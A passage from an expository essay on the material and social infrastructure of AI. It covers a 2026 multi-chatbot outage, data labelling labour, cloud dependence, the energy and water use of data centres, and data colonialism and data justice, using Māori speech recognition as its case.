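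People can also learn from an outage that they depend on something without learning what it is. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down on the same morning, which *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) calls unusual. *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee. *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (Bell, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI apologised to the other companies that use its machines.

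Anthropic was an obvious candidate. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in June that Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month for a data centre that is also in Memphis. Many Claude users probably did not know that it might run in a building owned by the maker of a rival chatbot. But nobody has publicly confirmed that the Memphis failure brought Claude down, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the three companies share an unseen dependency or the outages overlapped by chance.

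The same problem arose in February, when Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, withdrew about 1,100 blocks of internet addresses by mistake. Haranas cites a report that customers might not have recognised Cloudflare as the cause. Star and Ruhleder's last property therefore needs qualifying, because although a breakdown makes people notice that they depend on something, they often need an investigation, or a company willing to explain itself, to find out what it is.

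### Invisible work

People who maintain a system can be as easy to overlook as its servers. Star and the sociologist Anselm Strauss argued in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (1999) that whether work is visible depends on who is looking and what they record. A hospital's files list a patient's drugs and operations but may omit the hour a nurse spent calming the patient. Bowker and Star describe how nurses in Iowa classified nursing tasks so that hospitals would record such work. But the nurses also knew that managers could use detailed records to monitor them.

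Data work, the human labour of collecting, labelling, rating and checking data for AI systems, is often invisible in this sense. Workers draw boxes around pedestrians in video from cars, transcribe speech, compare two answers from a chatbot, or read violent text so that a filter can learn to block it. Some work while a product is in use. *Ghost Work* (2019), by the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri, describes an Uber driver who has shaved off his beard and no longer matches the photograph on file. Software flags the mismatch and, without the driver ever knowing, a woman in Hyderabad compares the two pictures and decides whether he can start work.

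Gray and Suri cite a survey in which 8 per cent of American adults had earned money through on-demand platforms in the previous year. That figure includes drivers and cleaners, so it greatly overstates the number of data workers. Figures on pay are more reliable. In *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Kotaro Hara and colleagues (2018) used records of 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers on Mechanical Turk, the marketplace that ImageNet's makers had used. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4 per cent earned more than the American federal minimum wage of $7.25. Pay was low mainly because workers spent unpaid time looking for tasks and doing work that they abandoned or that was rejected.

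### Contracting chains and the companies' replies

Large AI companies often buy data work through contractors. In the best-documented case, reported by *Time* in January 2023, OpenAI signed contracts worth about $200,000 with Sama, an outsourcing company whose staff in Kenya labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, roughly six to nine times the $1.32 to $2 that the workers took home. Workers said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, and several said the material had scarred them mentally.

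Sama disputed parts of this. It put the number of passages at 70 and take-home pay at up to $3.74, and said the $12.50 also covered buildings, managers and quality checks. That is a fair objection to treating the whole difference as profit. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. This shows how, in a contracting chain, the company that needs the labels can specify them in detail while another company answers for the conditions.

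Those conditions also affect the data. For *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Milagros Miceli and Julian Posada examined 210 sets of task instructions and held 55 interviews with workers, managers and clients of three platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina. They found that the instructions reflected the clients' worldview, and that workers who badly needed the money had little room to question it. When such workers agree on a label, they may all be following the same instruction, so their agreement is weak evidence that the label is right.

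Miceli also leads the Data Workers' Inquiry, which since 2024 has paid data workers in several countries to investigate their own workplaces. The workers publish essays, films and podcasts under their own names or anonymously. These accounts are good evidence that particular working conditions exist, and they cover things an outside interviewer might not think to ask about. Because the participants are not a random sample, the accounts cannot show how common those conditions are.

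In 2025 a dispute broke out much closer to the AI companies' headquarters. GlobalLogic, a contractor owned by Hitachi, employs people to rate and rewrite the answers of Google's AI products, and hires some of them through other contractors. According to *Wired*, "super raters" employed directly by GlobalLogic earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through the other contractors earned $18 to $22 for the same work. Workers had begun to organise over pay and conditions, and in August more than 200 lost their jobs. Two filed complaints with the American labour board, alleging unfair dismissal. The timing is consistent with retaliation but doesn't prove it. Google said that the raters worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, which were responsible for their conditions.

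The super raters, many of whom had advanced degrees, are an example of a wider shift towards expert annotators. In September 2025 xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, dismissed about 500 general annotators, a third of its annotation team, and announced that it would hire ten times as many specialists in fields such as science and medicine. The following month Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, said it paid more than 30,000 contractors an average of over $85 an hour. Gray and Suri had anticipated this kind of change, arguing that each task software takes over creates new work for people just beyond what software can do, so the work changes more than it disappears. Expert annotators earn far more than the workers in Nairobi did, but the GlobalLogic raters lost their jobs just as easily, and Mercor's average does not show how many hours of work its contractors can get.

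### How researchers read a cloud company's manuals

AI companies also need computing power, and most rent at least some of it. Cloud computing lets customers use a provider's machines over a network instead of buying their own. *Big AI* (van der Vlist, Helmond and Ferrari, 2024) examines the three largest providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and how their position affects everyone who builds on them. The paper uses "Big AI" to mean the way AI has come to depend on the infrastructure, resources and investment of such companies.

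Their method is *technography*, which means describing a technical system by closely reading related documents, such as manuals, product pages, financial reports and press releases. Researchers use these to work out how the system fits together and how its owner wants others to use it, while staying wary of the sales language.

The researchers first used business databases and company announcements to trace investments, acquisitions and partnerships. They then wrote programs to collect every product page the three providers listed, sorted the 852 products into categories, and recorded which pages mentioned which other products. They drew these mentions as networks and marked the products whose pages used terms such as "AI" or "machine learning".

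| | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments in other companies | 132 | 211 | 238 |
| Acquisitions | 99 | 214 | 260 |
| Spending on acquisitions | $36.9 billion | over $188 billion | $41.8 billion |
| Cloud products whose pages mention AI | 9% | 36.8% | 49.2% |

The team did not separate AI companies from others in the first three rows, so those figures reflect general buying power more than AI. The last row partly reflects how each company writes its manuals. Amazon had the largest cloud business of the three but by far the lowest share of pages that mention AI. Only 86 of the 852 products belonged to the category for AI and machine learning, but pages in many other categories mentioned AI. Van der Vlist and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is becoming a mundane part of cloud computing.

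### The three-layer stack

They describe AI as a stack with three layers:

- *Infrastructure* is the chips, servers, storage and networks.
- *Models* are the trained systems, whether the provider's own or another company's.
- *Applications* are the finished tools, such as software that answers calls for a shop.

All three companies sell products in every layer. An "ecosystem" of outside developers builds on the stack and sells through the providers' online marketplaces. A cloud company can therefore rent infrastructure to a start-up, run the marketplace where the start-up sells its products, and compete with it at the same time.

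van der Vlist and colleagues also describe how start-ups become dependent. A provider offers a new company free cloud credits, training and technical advice. The company builds its product with the provider's tools, and by the time the credits run out it would be expensive to move. Luitse, who used archived pages to follow the same three platforms from 2017 to 2021, calls one part of this vertical integration. Because a provider designs its layers to work together, a developer who uses one layer has a reason to use the others.

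These documents are better evidence for the design of the stack than for its effects. Developers rely on the manuals, so a false description of how two products connect would soon cause complaints. But Luitse points out that companies write such material in their own interest, and that the details of control are likely to be in contracts that outsiders cannot read. Van der Vlist and colleagues did not interview customers or measure the cost of changing provider, so they did not show lock-in directly, though it is a reasonable inference from their findings. The study of AI projects in the Danish public sector offers some support from the customers' side, since it found global platform companies behind local suppliers.

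The data are also old. The team collected the product pages in January 2023, only weeks after the release of ChatGPT.

### Investment and computing contracts since the study

The study's main example of a partnership was OpenAI, which then used Microsoft as its only cloud provider. A restructuring in October 2025 left Microsoft with about 27 per cent of OpenAI. OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services but became free to use other providers, and within a week it had agreed to spend $38 billion with Amazon. Data work has also attracted large investors. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, one of the biggest suppliers of labelled data.

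Anthropic's prospectus, published before its shares went on sale in 2026, gives details that technographers usually lack. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company had committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases. At least $389.9 billion of this, or 82 per cent, was for Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. Anthropic owes much of the money regardless of how much customers use its models. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, so the commitments equalled more than 14 years of sales at that rate, although sales were growing very fast.

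Some cloud suppliers also own shares in the AI companies they supply. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its Class N shares as mainly "strategic business partners". These shares normally carry no vote, so the partners' influence would come more from supplying computing power than from voting. Suppliers also depend on Anthropic, since one that has built data centres for it would suffer if Anthropic could not pay.

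The prospectus is evidence against the claim that Anthropic's own customers are locked in. Many have no long-term commitment and can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, though they still have to rewrite and retest their products before changing models. Anthropic has been offering discounts for multi-year deals with a minimum spend, which suggests that it sees customers' freedom to leave as a risk.

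### Open weights and new suppliers

The strongest argument against the dependence claim is that Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and other developers have released open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Whether an organisation can run one on its own machines depends largely on memory. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on two data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Storing each weight in half a byte reduces this to 35 gigabytes, which can fit on a powerful desktop computer, but usually causes some loss of quality. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each needs at least 13 of the same chips. These figures exclude the memory a model needs for the text it is processing.

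A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own premises is in much the same position as the organisations that kept their email in November 2026. A cloud outage would not stop the model, and its developer could not withdraw the weights or change them overnight. But the hospital would have to maintain the machines itself and would still need someone else to train the next version. If it had only one server room, it would also have nowhere to move its work if that room were damaged, whereas Amazon's customers could move theirs to the company's other sites when drone strikes damaged its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

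New cloud companies also weaken the claim, because they give AI developers more sellers to choose from. Anthropic's suppliers include SpaceXAI, as well as Nscale and Lambda, which specialise in renting out AI chips. A study limited to Amazon, Microsoft and Google would now miss part of the market. But more sellers do not always mean a more secure supply. 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, explains that SpaceX rented out the Memphis site after slow connections and mismatched chips had made it hard to use for training Grok. Elon Musk has said that SpaceX might need the capacity back and can end the deal early with enough notice.

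Newer suppliers also buy many of their chips from the same company, Nvidia. Van der Vlist and colleagues put its share of the world market for graphics processors, the chips most often used for AI, at over 80 per cent. Two of the alternatives they mention come from Google and Amazon, so a developer who avoids Nvidia may come to rely more on a large cloud provider.

The dependence claim therefore still holds more strongly for some layers than for others. Open weights have made it much weaker for models, at least for organisations that can make do with a model they can run themselves. It is also weaker for applications, where many customers can leave at short notice. In infrastructure, the three companies have more competitors than they did in 2023, but a developer that wants to train a leading model still has to commit very large sums, years ahead, to a small number of suppliers.

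## AI as material infrastructure: energy, water and minerals

Nvidia designs most of the chips used for AI. It gets gold, tantalum, tin and tungsten from 259 companies on six continents, according to *The supply chain capitalism of AI* (Valdivia, 2024). The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chips, which go into data centres that need electricity to run them and often water to cool them. The chips become waste within about three to five years. Recyclers recover some of the material, but a large part ends up in incinerators or landfill.

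### From mine to waste dump

The best-known attempt to follow such a chain is *Anatomy of an AI System* (2018), an essay and large diagram by Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler. They traced one product, the Amazon Echo smart speaker, from ore through smelters, factories, container ships and data centres to the dump. For *Atlas of AI* (2021), which covers the whole industry, Crawford visited some of the places involved, including a lithium mine in Nevada. She argues that AI companies extract labour and data as well as minerals.

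Researchers who use this method start with a product or component and work backwards through the firms that assembled it, using company reports, the business press and site visits. They then work forwards to whoever throws it away. At each stage they ask who does the work, what it uses up and who lives nearby. Valdivia adds the anthropologist Anna Tsing's idea of "supply chain capitalism", in which subcontractors are legally independent but must still meet the requirements of the whole chain.

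Supply-chain mapping is good at finding connections that a user would never see, but tracing them is slow even for insiders. Crawford and Joler mention that Intel needed more than four years to make sure that its processors contained no tantalum from the Congo. The maps also rarely show what share of a mine's output goes to AI. If AI chips take 1 per cent of a mine's tungsten, it would be misleading to attribute all of the mine's pollution to AI.

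Valdivia objects that critics have said a lot about lithium although it is not a key material for AI, since the chips are mainly silicon and copper. Lehuedé (2024), in *An elemental ethics for artificial intelligence*, includes lithium because phones and other wireless devices supply data to AI systems, but acknowledges that electric vehicles account for most of the demand. Lithium now has a more direct role in AI than when Valdivia wrote, which weakens the objection somewhat. Computers running AI can change their power use by more than half within a second, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, describes batteries, including lithium-ion ones, as critical for absorbing these swings in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

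### Fieldwork in Querétaro

Valdivia studied data centres in Querétaro, a Mexican state two hours' drive from the capital, which had 10 in late 2023 and plans for 18 more. She spent three months in Mexico, visited data centres and interviewed 16 people from the industry, environmental groups and the public. She recruited many of them through other participants, so the interviews are better evidence of what the arguments were than of how many people held each view.

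Some of the data centres only stored data and had no connection with AI. Their operators were reluctant to discuss their clients, and Valdivia could not find out how much water the industry used.

During Valdivia's stay, people from Maconí, an Indigenous community in the mountains, walked for five days to protest outside the city hall. In 2006 the community had agreed to let the state take water from its springs in return for drinking water and better infrastructure. The state built a 123-kilometre aqueduct, which carries almost 50 million cubic metres a year to the city of Querétaro and its industrial parks. Valdivia reports that the state did not keep its side of the agreement. A resident described a four-hour trip each day to carry home 10 or 20 litres of water.

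The study documents real hardship, but its evidence that data centres caused it is weak. The agreement is much older than the present building boom, and the aqueduct also supplies households and other industries. The resident blamed a lack of rain and a mine. Valdivia cites a local group's figures showing that industry's share of water consumption rose from 4 per cent in 2003 to 40 per cent in 2018, but the figures cover every industry in a state with many car and aerospace factories. She also writes in her introduction that Maconí's water could supply the industrial parks in the future, but later writes that it already does.

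The state government has responded to local campaigners but not to the study. A spokesperson told the environmental news site Mongabay that "the water is for citizen consumption, not for the industry", and added that only the federal National Water Commission can allocate water to industry. The spokesperson thus shifted responsibility to the commission without saying how much water the data centres use. By then, 32 data centres were planned, and in 2024 the state had suffered its worst drought in a century. Residents of one village blamed a Microsoft data centre for water and power cuts. Microsoft said it had investigated and found no sign that its buildings were responsible. Meter readings from the buildings and the local wells would help settle the dispute.

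### How to count power and water

Engineers summarise a data centre's use of resources with two ratios. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the energy used by the whole building divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of litres the site uses for each kilowatt-hour of computing. Power stations use water too, so a full count has an on-site and an off-site part:

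- total electricity = computing energy × PUE
- on-site water = computing energy × WUE
- off-site water = total electricity × litres used per kilowatt-hour generated

Suppose a data centre's computers use 100 million kilowatt-hours a year and are cooled by evaporating water, with a PUE of 1.2 and a WUE of 1 litre per kilowatt-hour. If its power stations use 2 litres per kilowatt-hour, the data centre uses 100 million litres on site and the power stations use 240 million. Switching to dry cooling might cut the WUE to zero but raise the PUE to 1.4. The site would then use no cooling water, while the power stations would use 280 million litres. Total water use would fall from 340 to 280 million litres, but all of it would be drawn where the power stations are, so the switch would benefit the data centre's neighbours and might harm people living near a power station.

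The ratios can mislead people who use them to grade data centers. If this owner installs chips that do the same work with half the energy and the cooling system still uses 20 million kilowatt-hours, total electricity use falls from 120 million to 70 million kilowatt-hours, but the PUE worsens from 1.2 to 1.4.

A count of AI's energy and water use also has to separate training a model from using it, which engineers call inference. Training takes a concentrated burst of computation for each new model, while inference continues for as long as people send requests. Cruzes writes in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) that inference often accounts for most of the energy and water used.

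### From one prompt to a year

In August 2025 Google published figures for the median text prompt in its Gemini apps: 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water. The electricity includes cooling and idle machines, but the water is only what the data centres themselves consume. If people sent a billion such prompts a day, the yearly totals would be:

- 0.24 watt-hours × 1 billion × 365 = 87.6 million kilowatt-hours
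- 0.26 millilitres × 1 billion × 365 = 94.9 million litres

At 2 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, the power stations would add about 175 million litres. The electricity equals about 0.02 per cent of what the world's data centres used in 2025.

This calculation can greatly underestimate total energy use because it multiplies the number of prompts by the median, and some prompts use vastly more than the median. The IEA says that generating video, or having a model reason at length or work as an agent, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. If one prompt in a hundred used 1,000 times the median and the rest used the median, the yearly total would be about 11 times as high. However, the IEA also reports that the energy needed for a given task has been falling at least tenfold a year. A figure from August 2025 is therefore a poor guide to the energy the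 same prompt uses today, and an even poorer guide to the energy used by the tasks people now give AI.

The total also excludes training. Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI wants our water* estimates that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took 700,000 litres of cooling water. At Google's rate, 2.7 billion prompts would use as much, which is less than three days' worth in this example. The comparison mixes two companies and two generations of technology, and current models need far more training than GPT-3 did, but it shows why heavy use can soon consume more water than a single training run.

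### Official estimates of electricity use

National and world estimates cover all data centres, including those that handle email and video streaming, so they are upper limits for AI. The world figures below come from the IEA, and the 2024 figure is in its *Energy demand from AI*. The American figures come from the *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a study from a government-funded laboratory.

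| Data centres in | Electricity (terawatt-hours) | Share of all electricity |
|---|---|---|
| World, 2024 | 415 | 1.5% |
| World, 2025 | 485 | about 1.7% |
| World, 2030 (projection) | 950 | about 3% |
| United States, 2024 | 192 | 4.7% |
| United States, 2030 (central projection) | 649 | 11.8% |
| United States, 2030 (full range) | 521–843 | 9.5–15.3% |

A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. The share for 2025 is calculated from the growth rates in the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, which are 17 per cent for data centres and 3 per cent for all electricity. Electricity use by data centres built mainly for AI grew by 50 per cent. In November 2026 the IEA was still warning that data centre demand could double by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

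The two projections for 2030 are hard to reconcile, because if both were right, the United States' share of the world's data-centre electricity use would rise from 46 per cent to 68 per cent in six years. In 2025 the IEA expected data centres in the United States to use about 430 terawatt-hours by 2030, a third less than Smith and colleagues now project. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to assumptions about how many servers and AI chips companies will buy. They also count all of the world's custom-made AI chips as being in the United States, because nobody publishes where they are. Their projection may therefore be somewhat high, although their range already allows for 15 per cent fewer chips.

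### A thousandfold error in *Empire of AI*

*Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, describes a data centre that Google proposed to build in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile. The first edition said the data centre could use more than a thousand times as much water as all 88,000 residents. Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, challenged this figure in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (2025). The figure implied that each resident used less than a fifth of a litre a day, far less than a person has to drink to survive.

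Hao (2025) confirmed the error that December. Google's environmental report gave the data centre's water use as 169 litres a second, or 5.33 billion litres a year. A Chilean government document listed residents' use in 2019 as 5,097,946 litres, but the figure was actually in cubic metres, each equal to 1,000 litres. The ratio of the data centre's use to the residents' is therefore 1.045, rather than the 1,045 used in the book. In the corrected sentence, the data centre could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos. The corrected figure for residents is 159 litres a day each, which is plausible given the Chilean average of 180 that Masley cites.

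Hao and Masley still disagree about whether to discount the 169 litres a second, the most Google would have been allowed to take. Masley points to Google's data centres at The Dalles in Oregon, which had the same limit and used about a fifth of it. He assumes a slightly larger share for Cerrillos, 3.8 million litres a day. (He converts this to 1.77 billion litres a year, but it comes to 1.39 billion.) Hao replies that any discount would be speculation and that companies sometimes ask for more later, as Amazon did when it asked to raise the limit at its data centres in Aragon, Spain, by 48 per cent. Masley also prefers to compare the data centre with the whole water system, which serves about 650,000 people and supplied 54.1 billion litres in 2019.

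| Proposed data centre compared with | At Google's maximum | At Masley's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Residents of Cerrillos | 105% | 27% |
| The whole water system | 9.8% | 2.6% |

All four percentages follow from the published figures. The maximum is the right number for an official deciding whether the pipes and wells could cope on the worst day. Expected use matters more for the effect on an aquifer over ten years, but Masley's estimate is based on one site in another country. "Could use" accurately describes a maximum, though many readers will take it as a forecast.

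Hao also corrected a second passage, which said that AI worldwide could "consume" 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside, had projected that amount for withdrawal, not consumption. Withdrawal is all the water taken from a source, while consumption is the part that does not return, mostly because it evaporates. The same study put consumption at 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres, about a tenth as much. Most of the withdrawal takes place at power stations, which return nearly all of the water to the river or lake. Hao now writes "use" and explains that the figure includes water used to generate electricity. The confusion is common, and Mongabay, for example, gives 6.6 billion cubic metres as the amount that AI data centres themselves may demand.

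### Why local and global figures point in opposite directions

Even the highest projection for AI's water use in 2027 is under 0.2 per cent of the roughly 4,000 billion cubic metres of fresh water that people withdraw worldwide each year. This percentage does little to explain the protests in Chile, because water shortages are local. A data centre that takes a tenth of one district's supply is a serious matter for that district but barely changes the global figure. Yearly averages also hide peaks in demand, because evaporative cooling needs the most water on the hottest days, when households and farms tend to need more as well.

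Companies' own reports show that many data centres are in dry places. For 2023, Mongabay cites Microsoft as saying that 42 per cent of its data centres' water came from areas with water stress, and Google as saying that 15 per cent of its consumption was in areas with high water scarcity. The companies use different categories, so the percentages do not show which does more harm.

Lehuedé interviewed three members of MOSACAT, the group that opposed Google's plan in Cerrillos, and joined them on a 2022 march where a popular slogan was that the water shortage was robbery, not drought. Valdivia saw almost the same words on signs in Querétaro. The activists hardly mentioned AI. They spoke of water as part of their way of life and not just as a resource they owned, so showing that a data centre uses a small percentage of the water does not address their objection.

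Masley asks people to compare a data centre with a region's other uses of water. He sees data centres as an industry that pays taxes and takes a modest share of the water, and *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026) makes the same case. The comparison is useful because a farm or factory may well use more water and attract no protest. But the tax income may not reach the people whose wells run low, and comparing totals cannot show whether it does.

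### Which claims survive

An ordinary question to a chatbot does not use much electricity or water. The IEA calculates that replacing every web search in the world with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1 per cent of the electricity data centres use now. Generating long videos or running agents for hours may use a lot, but fewer published measurements exist for these tasks.

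Claims about rapid growth in electricity use are much better supported. Smith and colleagues calculate that data centres could account for a third of the growth in American electricity demand between 2024 and 2030. The IEA expects growing demand to raise prices where supply is already tight, but says it can lower them where a grid has spare capacity, because more customers then share the grid's fixed costs.

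Researchers have to determine separately for each place whether data centres have already left people short of water. Valdivia did not establish this for Querétaro, and the dispute over Cerrillos concerns a proposal. In Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimal Viable Project Architecture*, the architect Marina Otero Verzier says that data centres in Quilicura, another part of greater Santiago, have drawn on local wetlands and affected the whole ecosystem. Testing her claim would require records of the wetlands' water level, rainfall and the amount each user pumped.

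The supply-chain critics are right that AI depends on mines, factories and dumps, but nobody has worked out AI's share of the damage at most of these sites. Waste is especially poorly documented. Mongabay reports that less than a quarter of the world's electronic waste is properly collected and recycled, and that no global figures exist for data centres alone. Measuring only electricity use can make the waste problem look smaller than it is. When Smith and colleagues assume that AI chips last four years instead of five, their projection of electricity use in 2030 falls by 9 per cent because fewer machines are running, but owners would be throwing chips away sooner.

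Valdivia's complaint about secrecy holds up best, and official statisticians face the same secrecy. Smith and colleagues had no meter readings for the whole country, so they estimated electricity use by multiplying market researchers' counts of servers and chips by the power each was likely to draw. The market researchers have since cut some of their forecasts of 2030 chip shipments by as much as half. The IEA has asked technology companies to disclose their energy use more systematically.

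## Who gains and who loses: data colonialism, data justice and data sovereignty

A data centre may draw water from a dry district so that people far away can use a chatbot. Scholars use several frameworks to judge whether such an arrangement is fair, including data colonialism, data justice, data feminism and Indigenous data sovereignty. These frameworks differ on where the unfairness lies, so scholars using different ones can reach different verdicts on the same system. Recordings of te reo Māori, the language of New Zealand's Indigenous people, make a good test case, because two organisations have used them to build speech recognition in very different ways.

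### Two ways to collect a language

Te Hiku Media is a charity in the far north of New Zealand that runs a radio station and, according to RNZ's *Media Releases*, belongs collectively to five iwi (tribes). It has archived its broadcasts since 1990. To train a speech model, it also needed recordings of younger speakers and learners, so it asked the public to read phrases aloud. *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, a blog post by the chipmaker NVIDIA, reports that more than 2,500 people signed up in ten days and supplied over 300 hours of labelled speech. Te Hiku collected the data under its own Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence and promised to use it only for the benefit of Māori.

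*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model's word error rate fell from 27 to 10 per cent as the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000 and the team adopted a newer design. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript, so a 1,000-word interview would have about 100 errors instead of about 270. The researchers work for Te Hiku and measured the error rate on a test set that Te Hiku made.

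OpenAI, by contrast, trained Whisper, a multilingual transcription model released in September 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) puts the te reo Māori portion at 1,381 hours, or 0.2 per cent. The true figure may be lower, because some English speech could have been mislabelled as Māori. OpenAI's paper on Whisper reports that most of the supposed Welsh translation data was English speech that software had misidentified.

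Four members of Te Hiku's team responded in a post, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). They asked where OpenAI had got Indigenous data, who had given it access, and who had given it the right to make something from the data and release the result.

### Data colonialism

The title of that post echoes a theory by media and communication scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), they define data colonialism as an emerging order that appropriates human life so that companies can continuously extract data from it for profit. According to a review on the LSE blog, they see this as an extension of colonialism and capitalism, while others see a new frontier.

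In Couldry and Mejias's account, companies first arrange daily life so that more of it passes through apps and devices that record it. They then describe the data as a natural resource that is simply there, like the land that colonisers called empty. People agree to terms they have little chance to understand or refuse. Couldry and Mejias compare these terms to the *Requerimiento*, a demand for submission that Spanish conquerors read aloud in Spanish to people who did not speak it. Finally, a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, combine the data and keep most of the profit.

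Couldry and Mejias (2022) think capitalism alone is too narrow an explanation. They argue that industrial capitalism itself grew out of the resources that European colonial powers had accumulated, and that the colonial frame applies to China as well as Europe and North America. Someone using this theory to assess an AI system would also ask what its makers took, from whom, and how the taking came to look normal.

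Whisper fits part of this account well, because OpenAI treated speech on the open web as available. In Hill (2026), *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, the Māori technologist Amber Craig likens current data practices to the Doctrine of Discovery, under which European states claimed land where other people already lived. The account's claim about profit fits less well, because OpenAI released Whisper for free. Te Hiku adapted the model to te reo and New Zealand English, which greatly reduced its errors, but decided on ethical grounds not to use it in its products.

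### Violence, copying and benefits

The most serious objection to the theory is that colonisers killed and enslaved people on an enormous scale, and that using the same word for data collection makes light of this. Couldry and Mejias reply that they are comparing the function of colonialism, which was to seize resources and make the seizure seem natural, not its methods. They add that companies do not need force because the markets and laws that make people depend on these companies already exist.

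This makes their meaning clear, but much of the word's power comes from the violence they set aside. The objection is weaker for te reo, since the link with colonial rule is direct. Leoni and colleagues describe more than 150 years of deliberate attempts to assimilate Māori and remove their language, one reason recordings of fluent speakers are scarce. The theory also covers a Londoner's search history, which has no such past. Couldry and Mejias regard this breadth as a strength. The Berkman Klein Center's *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (2021) quotes their claim that data colonialism offers "the most comprehensive perspective" on what is happening with data and technology. But such a broad theory does little to separate the worst cases from the mildest.

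Another objection is that data can be copied without loss. Te Hiku still has its archive whatever OpenAI downloads, whereas a family driven off its land no longer has the land. Couldry and Mejias answer that the resource is human life, not the file, and that constant monitoring deprives people of their autonomy. That reply works well for a phone that tracks its owner all day, but less well for a 1995 radio interview whose speaker nobody is monitoring. The speaker's more plausible loss is control over what others do with the recording. If a large company sold te reo lessons built on such material, Te Hiku might lose income and speakers might lose their say in how learners pronounce the language. Both losses could happen while the original stays intact, though nobody has measured how large they would be.

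Users also gain. *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026), an article from IEEE Spectrum, reports that only 4.3 per cent of New Zealanders speak te reo fluently, while about 30 per cent know more than a few words or phrases. ChatGPT answers fluently in standard te reo, so a learner with no fluent relatives can practise at any hour. The experts Chandran cites accept that such tools can help revive a language but warn against taking data without consent.

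Couldry and Mejias do not deny the benefits. They point out that colonisers also claimed to bring benefits, under the name of civilisation, and they argue correctly that this gave colonisers no right to what they took. But if the theory treats every benefit as another colonial justification, no benefit can count against it, and an official choosing between two speech systems still needs to know how much each would help people. In *Making data colonialism liveable*, Couldry and Mejias discuss regulation, using the jurist Carl Schmitt's account of how colonialism and international law developed together. As the title suggests, they worry that rules may make the taking tolerable without ending it.

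### Data justice

Linnet Taylor, who studies data governance, allows for benefits from the start. In *What is data justice?* (2017), she defines data justice as fairness in how people are made visible, represented and treated as a result of the digital data they produce. Her framework has three pillars, each of which combines a freedom to do something with a freedom from something:

- *Visibility*: people should be able to have data represent them, and also to keep information private.
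- *Engagement with technology*: they should share in the benefits of data, and also be free to decide which technologies to use.
- *Non-discrimination*: they should be able to challenge bias, and governments should prevent discriminatory treatment.

India's biometric identity system, one of Taylor's examples, shows why she wants both halves of the first pillar. A poor family may need to be in the database to collect its food ration, but the same record could make the family easier to monitor. De Souza and Martin (2021) make the tension explicit by calling this pillar "(in)visibility".

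Te reo speakers face the same choice. Software will go on misunderstanding them if they keep all recordings out of AI training, but letting everything in may include stories or genealogies that a family considers private. Speakers got some visibility and benefit from Whisper but had no practical way to opt out, since few could have known that OpenAI was using their voices. People who took part in Te Hiku's campaign, by contrast, chose to do so and knew its purpose.

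Data justice therefore adds the question of whether people can both take part and refuse. It does not settle who should answer when members of a group disagree. One speaker may be happy to publish a recording that names relatives who object. Taylor raises this problem herself in the interview *Global Data Justice*, asking who the "we" is that decides how people become visible. Other scholars use the term differently. *Data justice* (Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero, 2022) traces several traditions that share a move from digital rights towards wider questions of social justice. A claim that a system violates "data justice" is therefore unclear unless the critic says which version applies.

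### Data feminism and a lost dialect

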